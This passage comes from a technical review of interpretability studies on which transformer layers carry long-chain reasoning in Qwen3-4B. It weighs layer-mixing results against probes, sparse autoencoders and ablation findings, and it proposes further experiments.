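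This comparison shows where the difference between thinking and direct answers is most visible. Some difference is bound to appear near the output, because a model about to write "wait" must produce a different final vector from one about to write the answer. The result is consistent with the last third's role in Qwen3-4B, but it can't show which weights make a model think, because the same weights produced both kinds of response.

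Another complication is the length of the residual stream vector, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues found also rises sharply in the last quarter. Length and feature activation had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 in four models. They interpret the length as a signal of how intensely the model is reasoning, but longer vectors might also raise the feature activations. If a vector grows from length 10 to length 50 and a feature grows from 2 to 10, the feature is five times stronger but still makes up the same share of the vector. A fairer comparison across layers would report that share, or compare reasoning features with unrelated features at the same layer.

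Zhang, Ding and colleagues also shrank unusually long vectors to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. Accuracy fell much further than when they shrank the same proportion of vectors at random. This is good evidence that the long vectors matter, but the test covers only those layers, so it doesn't show that they matter more than the middle layers.

Removing information often does the most harm in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared these layers in two models trained on a task with nested brackets. A probe, or simple classifier, read the information most accurately in the last layer, but deleting the direction it used there had almost no effect. Deletion did the most harm at layer 7 in one model (layers 0 to 11) and at layer 19 in the other (layers 0 to 23). Late reasoning features could similarly be traces of work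 that earlier layers have already done.

These features also may not represent reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyzes a simplified case in which reasoning consists of one stable signal plus varied activity spread over many directions. If the stable signal has size 1 and the varied activity has a total length of 3 spread over 100 directions, the varied activity is typically only 3/√100 = 0.3 in each direction. An autoencoder that keeps only the strongest entries will then usually keep the stable signal, which might be just a habit of phrasing, and discard most of the varied activity.

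Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, trained autoencoders only on layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which they chose in advance as a typical intermediate layer. Their results therefore cannot show which layers carry reasoning, but they give a reason not to measure it by response length. Suppressing one highly active feature during the thinking section made responses 454% longer and added about 34 expressions such as "wait" or "hmm" per thousand tokens, but the variety of words fell by 63% and the model stopped giving boxed answers.

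Damaging a layer can therefore make the output longer and more hesitant without improving the reasoning. Something similar may have happened in Wu and colleagues' range [0, 11], where responses more than doubled in length and accuracy fell.

### Abstract rules in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the middle layers without using sparse autoencoders. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, they looked for the depth at which a model represents a rule independently of the words that express it. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words but both follow the pattern ABBA.

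They trained a probe on one set of words to recognize the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set. It worked best in the middle layers. In roughly the same layers, a second probe became worse at identifying the words themselves. The middle layers therefore seem to turn particular words into more general relationships. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader theory of this kind, in which shallow layers extract features, intermediate layers carry out complex logic and deep layers integrate the results.

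Zhang, Shen and colleagues also found that skipping a middle layer disturbed later layers more than skipping an outer one. In one model, they ranked attention heads by how strongly each seemed to combine information, based on how the heads' activity varied together as the model wrote. Removing the top-ranked heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. However, they calculated the rankings from responses to only 10 GSM8K questions.

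The study reports the same overall pattern in Qwen3-4B, which makes the result relevant to the central pair. But most of the models it tested, including Qwen3-4B, were pretrained base models with no reasoning training. If the middle layers already form abstract rules at that stage, that ability cannot be what distinguishes a Thinking model from its Instruct counterpart. Post-training may have taught the model to use the ability more often or for longer, but the study did not test that.

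### Where the methods agree

The table compares the main results. Hidden-state distance and curvature, which also rank layers, are left out because they guided merging methods already discussed.

| Method | Question | Depth found | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolating layer ranges (Wu and colleagues) | Which of the Thinking model's weights produce long reasoning in an Instruct host? | Middle and last thirds for the tag, all thirds for accuracy | Qwen3-4B siblings |
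| Zeroing one layer (Nepal and colleagues) | Which layers does mathematics need? | Layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama | Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, four versions each |
| Removing layers (Song and colleagues) | Which layers does grade-school mathematics need? | Middle and deep layers | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Transplanting a critical layer | Does a layer that both models need carry reasoning with it? | Layer 6 did not | Qwen3-4B Thinking into SDAR |
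| Steering (Zhao and colleagues) | Where can a vector change whether a model uses a written step? | Layers 15 to 22 of 28 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Sparse autoencoders (Zhang, Ding and colleagues) | Where do thinking and direct responses differ most visibly? | Last quarter | Qwen3 family |
| Rule probes and layer skipping (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) | Where do rules become independent of particular words? | Middle layers | Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models |

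Every method except the transplant points to the middle or later layers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because those layers make up about two thirds of a network. If five methods each gave a random depth, all five would fall in that range about 13% of the time. The methods also share a bias against the earliest layers. Removing those layers can destroy a model's ability to write coherent text, so researchers tend not to count them as reasoning layers even when the damage is severe.

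The agreement between Song and colleagues' removals and Wu and colleagues' interpolation is the most likely to be real. Both experiments change the network itself, measure accuracy in mathematics, and include a Qwen3 model. In both, changing the middle and deep layers had a large effect on accuracy. This makes it more plausible that much of the Thinking model's improvement comes through layers that were already important for mathematics, but it doesn't show that the two experiments are detecting the same computation.

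The studies agree about late layers mostly in wording, because they measured different things. Wu and colleagues found that weights from the last third of the Thinking model's layers can make an Instruct model write the closing tag. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that features of thinking text are strongest in the last quarter of the layers, in models whose weights did not change. Both results could arise because the last layers are closest to the output. The label "middle layers" is just as loose, since it covers a rule such as ABBA in a base model, a written step that influences the answer in a distilled model, and an accuracy gain from Thinking weights in an Instruct host.

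None of the other methods in the table tested whether changing particular layers makes a model start reasoning at length, so they neither confirm nor contradict the result that layers 12 to 35 are enough for the closing tag in Qwen3-4B.

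## What a layer-range result can and cannot show about mechanism

The evidence for layers 12 to 35 of Qwen3-4B comes only from interpolation. Wu and colleagues infer from it that the middle and later layers store most of the reasoning patterns. This inference depends on four assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the mixed weights contain reasoning and not just a cue to start it, that ranges with poor scores contain little of it, that the unmixed layers don't hide any effects, and that a big change in the output reflects a big change inside the model.

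### Both models can already reason

Before any mixing, the Instruct model answers 46.6% of AIME'25 questions correctly and the Thinking model answers 80.4%, so the experiment can only be about this 34-point gap and the difference in style.

Rewriting the formula for a mixed layer makes this easier to see:

θ_l = θ_Instruct,l + λ · (θ_Thinking,l − θ_Instruct,l)

If a layer is identical in the two models, interpolating it has no effect, even if the layer is essential. The two models may share much of their mechanism for mathematics in this way, since Nepal and colleagues found that the same layers are critical before and after post-training.

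The siblings may still use different parts of those layers. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tracked each task's circuit, the small set of weight matrices and connections that the task depends on most. The circuits kept moving to other components, especially in attention, even on a gender task where the model was already more than 85% accurate before training. The tasks were short and simple, so long reasoning may behave differently.

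A model can also write a long chain of thought without using all of it to reach its answer. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in individual steps and found that nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a standard mathematics set had almost no influence on its answer. When they removed the least influential half of the steps from another model's reasoning, that model kept most of its accuracy. Their test could miss steps that help in ways unrelated to numbers. Still, a range of layers could plausibly make a model write many steps while providing only part of the benefit.

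### Storing reasoning, triggering it or writing the tag

A range of layers could produce thinking sections in three ways, each of which leads to a different prediction. It could store the reasoning, with weights that do something the host's own weights can't, such as noticing that a result looks wrong. It could trigger deliberation that relies on abilities the host already has. Or it could just write the tag, by raising the score of the token that closes the thinking section.

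| Role of the range | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Store | Given the first 50 tokens of a Thinking response, the unmixed host soon returns to its usual style, while the hybrid keeps deliberating and solves more problems |
| Trigger | Given the same opening, the unmixed host deliberates about as long as the hybrid and solves about as many problems |
| Tag | With the tags removed, the hybrid's responses match the host's in length, reflection and accuracy |

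The experimenter supplies the opening by adding the 50 tokens after the prompt, then lets the model continue. The opening should contain no tags. GPQA-Diamond is a good benchmark for this because the Instruct model's answers there are short.

Another option is to change the weights partway through a response. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a method that replaces chosen parts of a pretrained model with their fine-tuned versions, only at chosen token positions, to find where fine-tuned models store facts. The same method could use the hybrid's weights for the first 50 tokens of a response and the Instruct model's weights for the rest. If the deliberation continues after the switch, the mixed range was needed only to start it.

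A model caches some of attention's results for earlier positions, so after the switch to the Instruct model, the cache for the first 50 positions would still hold results from the mixed weights. The experimenter can clear the cache and have the Instruct model reread the text, which is the same as supplying the opening tokens. If the deliberation continues with the original cache but stops with the rebuilt one, the words alone were not enough to trigger it.

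### Neighboring layers may no longer fit together

At the border of a mixed range, a layer receives input from a neighbor it was not trained with. For example, when an experimenter mixes only layers 12 to 35, the mixed layer 12 receives the output of the Instruct model's layer 11.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighboring layers depend on each other quite closely. In five of the seven model families studied, including Qwen2, layers tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. Neighboring layers' contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Layers further apart usually did not cancel each other. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

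Suppose the Thinking model's layer 11 adds 15 units in some direction and its layer 12 removes 40% of them, while the Instruct model's layer 11 adds 10 units and its layer 12 removes 10%. Both models end up with 9 units. A hybrid with the Instruct model's layer 11 and the Thinking model's layer 12 ends up with 6, a value that neither model's later layers were trained to handle. The real models' layers are probably much more compatible than this, because the correction develops during pretraining, which the two models share.

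A low score for a range is hard to interpret. Mixing only layers 0 to 11 lowers accuracy, but adding them when the other two thirds of the layers are already mixed raises it by 11 points. So these layers contain something useful, but mixing them alone may hide it because they fit poorly with the Instruct model's layer 12. A similar mismatch could explain why transplanting a Thinking layer into SDAR failed.

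An experimenter can check the fit by measuring how well each hybrid predicts ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles. If a hybrid does much worse than both siblings, the mixing has probably caused general damage. The experimenter could also briefly train the normalization weights on either side of the border, using only ordinary text. This text contains no long chains of thought, so any improvement in reasoning probably comes from Thinking weights that were already there but didn't fit their neighbors.

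### Later layers can compensate for a change

The layers after a changed range can also hide its effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this using a seven-billion-weight model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced one layer's output with its output from an unrelated prompt, then measured the score of the token the model had originally favored. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to that score, and its total effect also includes how later layers respond.

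When the researchers disrupted an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. If the disrupted layer had been adding 10 to the favored token's score, losing it would lower the score by only about 3. Some of the compensation came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the score but now lowered it less.

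This test measured factual recall in a single model, so the 70% figure may not apply to long reasoning in Qwen3-4B. Compensation could still distort comparisons between thirds of the network. If an experimenter restores the middle third of the full mixture to Instruct and later layers make up for the loss, the middle third will look less necessary than it is. The last third has no layers after it to compensate, so the comparison could exaggerate its importance.

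The unmixed upper layers of an Instruct host might also weaken any tendency toward deliberation introduced by the mixed layers below them. This could help explain why mixing only the first third of the layers produces no tags, while mixing it along with the middle third produces tags more often than mixing the middle third alone.

Measuring direct effects on a fixed text would show whether later layers counteract a change to earlier ones. The experimenter multiplies each layer's output by the closing tag's row in the output head, holding the final rescaling constant. If layers 24 to 35 lower the tag's score more after layers 12 to 23 are mixed, they are counteracting the change.

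### A small push can set off thousands of tokens

Each token a model generates depends on the tokens before it, so one early token can affect the rest of the response. For example, the untagged deliberation that Wu and colleagues recorded at λ = 0.4 began with "Hmm".

Suppose responses that begin with "Hmm" average 12,000 tokens and all others average 600. If the score of "Hmm" is 2 below that of the only alternative, the model begins with "Hmm" 12% of the time, and its responses average about 2,000 tokens. If mixing a few layers raises the score of "Hmm" by 4, the model begins with "Hmm" 88% of the time and the average rises to about 10,600 tokens, even if the model is no better at reasoning.

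The chance of stopping can have a similar effect. A model that has a 10% chance of ending its deliberation after each paragraph writes ten paragraphs on average. If the chance falls to 2%, it writes fifty.

The sudden rise in the think ratio between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 could also come from a gradual change inside the model. For example, a hidden score could equal 0.4 at λ = 0.5 and rise steadily by 5 for every 0.1 of λ. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) would turn that score into probabilities of 1% at λ = 0.4, 60% at 0.5 and 99.5% at 0.6, close to the think ratios of 1.4%, 59.6% and 100% observed on AIME'25.

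A score like this can also reproduce the results for layer ranges. If the Instruct model starts at −10, and mixing the first, middle and last thirds adds 2.0, 7.9 and 9.2, the predicted think ratios are within one percentage point of all seven published values. Because the score just adds these contributions, the thirds don't have to interact inside the model to produce the think ratios, though the interaction in accuracy still needs an explanation.

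The close fit is not strong evidence that the model works this way, because the calculation has four adjustable numbers and most of the published ratios are near 0% or 100%. But the calculation predicts that mixing the first and last thirds together, which Wu and colleagues did not try, would produce the tag in about 77% of responses.

Comparing next-token predictions on a fixed text avoids this feedback. The experimenter gives the same Thinking response to the Instruct model, the Thinking model and the hybrid, and compares their probabilities at every position. The share of the gap that the hybrid closes is

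1 − D(Thinking, hybrid) / D(Thinking, Instruct)

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If D is 0.40 for the Instruct model and 0.10 for the hybrid, the hybrid has closed 75% of the gap.

This test also takes much less compute than generating answers. One Thinking response to each AIME'25 problem totals about 684,000 tokens together, so testing all 666 contiguous ranges would require reading about 456 million tokens, compared with generating 22 billion. Reading is also faster per token, because the model can process many tokens at once.

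Comparing the results at different positions could help distinguish the three roles. A range that only writes the tag should close the gap mainly at the closing tag. A trigger should close it mainly in the first few tokens, and a store should close it throughout the response. The test doesn't measure whether the hybrid gets the right answer, so accuracy still has to be measured separately.

### Finding a behavior and changing it are different problems

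The best place to change a behavior may not be where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability recovered. To edit the fact, they changed the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model would give a false answer.

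A fact's measured location barely predicted where an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Edits averaged a success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Even in a version of the task designed to resemble the localization test, location explained only another 3% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

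Success from mixing layers 12 to 35 shows that changing them can produce long reasoning, but changing other layers might work just as well.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make a stronger version of this objection. They used a probe to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple steering worked much better at those heads than at random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was localized in them. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well as the chosen set. They also tested 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as full fine-tuning.

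Layer mixing is less vulnerable to this objection because it only adds what the Thinking model already contains, while training an edit can create a behavior in whatever weights it is allowed to change. If mixing the first third of the layers produces no tags, that is evidence about the Thinking model, but it doesn't show what those layers could learn to do. To test that, an experimenter could train only layers 0 to 11 of the Instruct model on the Thinking model's responses. If the trained model also reasons at length, then changes outside layers 12 to 35 can produce long reasoning too.

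Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that localization can help with editing, depending on how researchers choose the parts to edit. When they chose parts of a model by their effect on its output, editing those parts often worked no better than updating the whole model. They had more success when they located an intermediate step in the computation. For example, with facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found the feed-forward layers where the sport became readable from the activations, and edited only those layers. These edits held up better when they tested the same facts in a multiple-choice format, and were harder to undo by retraining the model on some of the original facts.

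The think ratio is an output measure, so choosing layers by it may favor layers that format the response over layers that do the reasoning. A measure of behavior during the reasoning, such as whether the model rechecks a wrong result, might be a better guide.

Later results are mixed. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that localized feed-forward layers were important for selectively removing identities from models that handle images and text. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing particular attention heads can remove particular capabilities. However, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes an experiment in which facts were planted in known sets of weights in Qwen2.5-7B. The localization method identified the right set in 17 of 18 blind comparisons, but the set that held the fact was the better one to edit in only 17 of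 36 cases.

*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a fact's location did little to predict the effect of a strong intervention, but the response to a weak intervention predicted it fairly well. An experimenter could apply this to layer ranges by mixing each range at λ = 0.2, measuring how much the model's predictions change on a fixed text, and running the full test only on the most promising ranges.

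### What layer mixing does well

Despite these objections, layer mixing has an advantage over probes and feature maps because it measures the effect of changing the weights. If changing only layers 12 to 35 raises the think ratio from 0% to 100%, those changes caused the increase. The published comparison doesn't fully isolate the layer changes, because the sampling settings also differed and the weights outside the layers may have differed too. But both models are openly available, so other researchers can repeat the experiment without these differences.

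The results also help in choosing which layers to mix. Someone who can mix only 24 layers of this pair should choose the last 24 over the first 24, because mixing the last 24 gives higher accuracy with fewer tokens.

The same results may be less useful for choosing which layers to train. Chen and colleagues argue that a map of the important components made before training goes out of date as those components move. Merging avoids this problem because the weights don't change afterwards. They also found that feed-forward circuits move less than attention circuits. The closing tag in Qwen3-4B depends mostly on feed-forward networks, so a map for the tag might stay accurate longer than most. To test whether the map helps, an experimenter could fine-tune only layers 12 to 35 of the Instruct model on reasoning examples and compare the result with fine-tuning other sets of 24 layers.

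### Four kinds of claim and the tests they need

A layer-range result can support claims of different strengths, and the stronger ones need more tests.

| Kind of claim | Example | Tests required |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | An Instruct host with layers 12 to 35 mixed at λ = 0.8 writes the closing tag on AIME'25 problems | Repeat the run with new answers |
| Causal, for this pair | The Thinking model's weights in layers 12 to 35 make this host deliberate | Measure thinking without the tag, keep the outer weights and sampling settings fixed, match the size of the change, supply the opening tokens, compare predictions on fixed text, and reverse host and donor |
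| General | The change to long reasoning depends mainly on the middle and later layers in models of this kind | Choose the ranges in advance and test them in several pairs from different developers |
| Mechanistic | Layers 12 to 23 detect that a step needs checking, and layers 24 to 35 turn this into "wait" | Swap activations between the two models and show that the effect is specific to steps that need checking |

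The published results support the behavioral claim and part of the causal one. Typhoon R1 is a reason for caution about the general claim, because it wrote thinking sections every time even though its last layers contained only a small share of the reasoning model.

Reversing host and donor would also test the weights outside the layers. At λ = 1, putting the Instruct model's layers 12 to 35 into the Thinking model gives the same 36 layers as putting the Thinking model's layers 0 to 11 into the Instruct model. The two hybrids differ only in the weights outside the layers, which come from the host. If just one hybrid writes the tag, those outer weights must cause the difference. If neither does, at least some of the Thinking model's weights in layers 12 to 35 are necessary for the tag.

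To swap activations, the experimenter gives both models the same text and, at a chosen layer, replaces the Instruct model's residual-stream vectors with the Thinking model's. The Instruct model's remaining layers then finish the computation. Its predictions will usually move closer to the Thinking model's as the swap moves later, because fewer Instruct layers remain. The useful result is therefore where the predictions change fastest. If most of the change comes between layers 12 and 23, those layers probably add the important information, and the Instruct model's upper layers can already use it.

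Even then, it would be unclear what the information represents. To test the example in the table, the experimenter could write a correct chain of thought and two variants, one with an arithmetic error in one step and one with only a harmless change in wording. The experimenter would run the Thinking model on all three versions, take its layer 23 output vectors at the end of that step, and substitute them for the corresponding vectors in an Instruct model reading the correct version. If the claim is right, vectors from the version with the error should make "wait" more likely, while vectors from the reworded version should leave its probability about the same.
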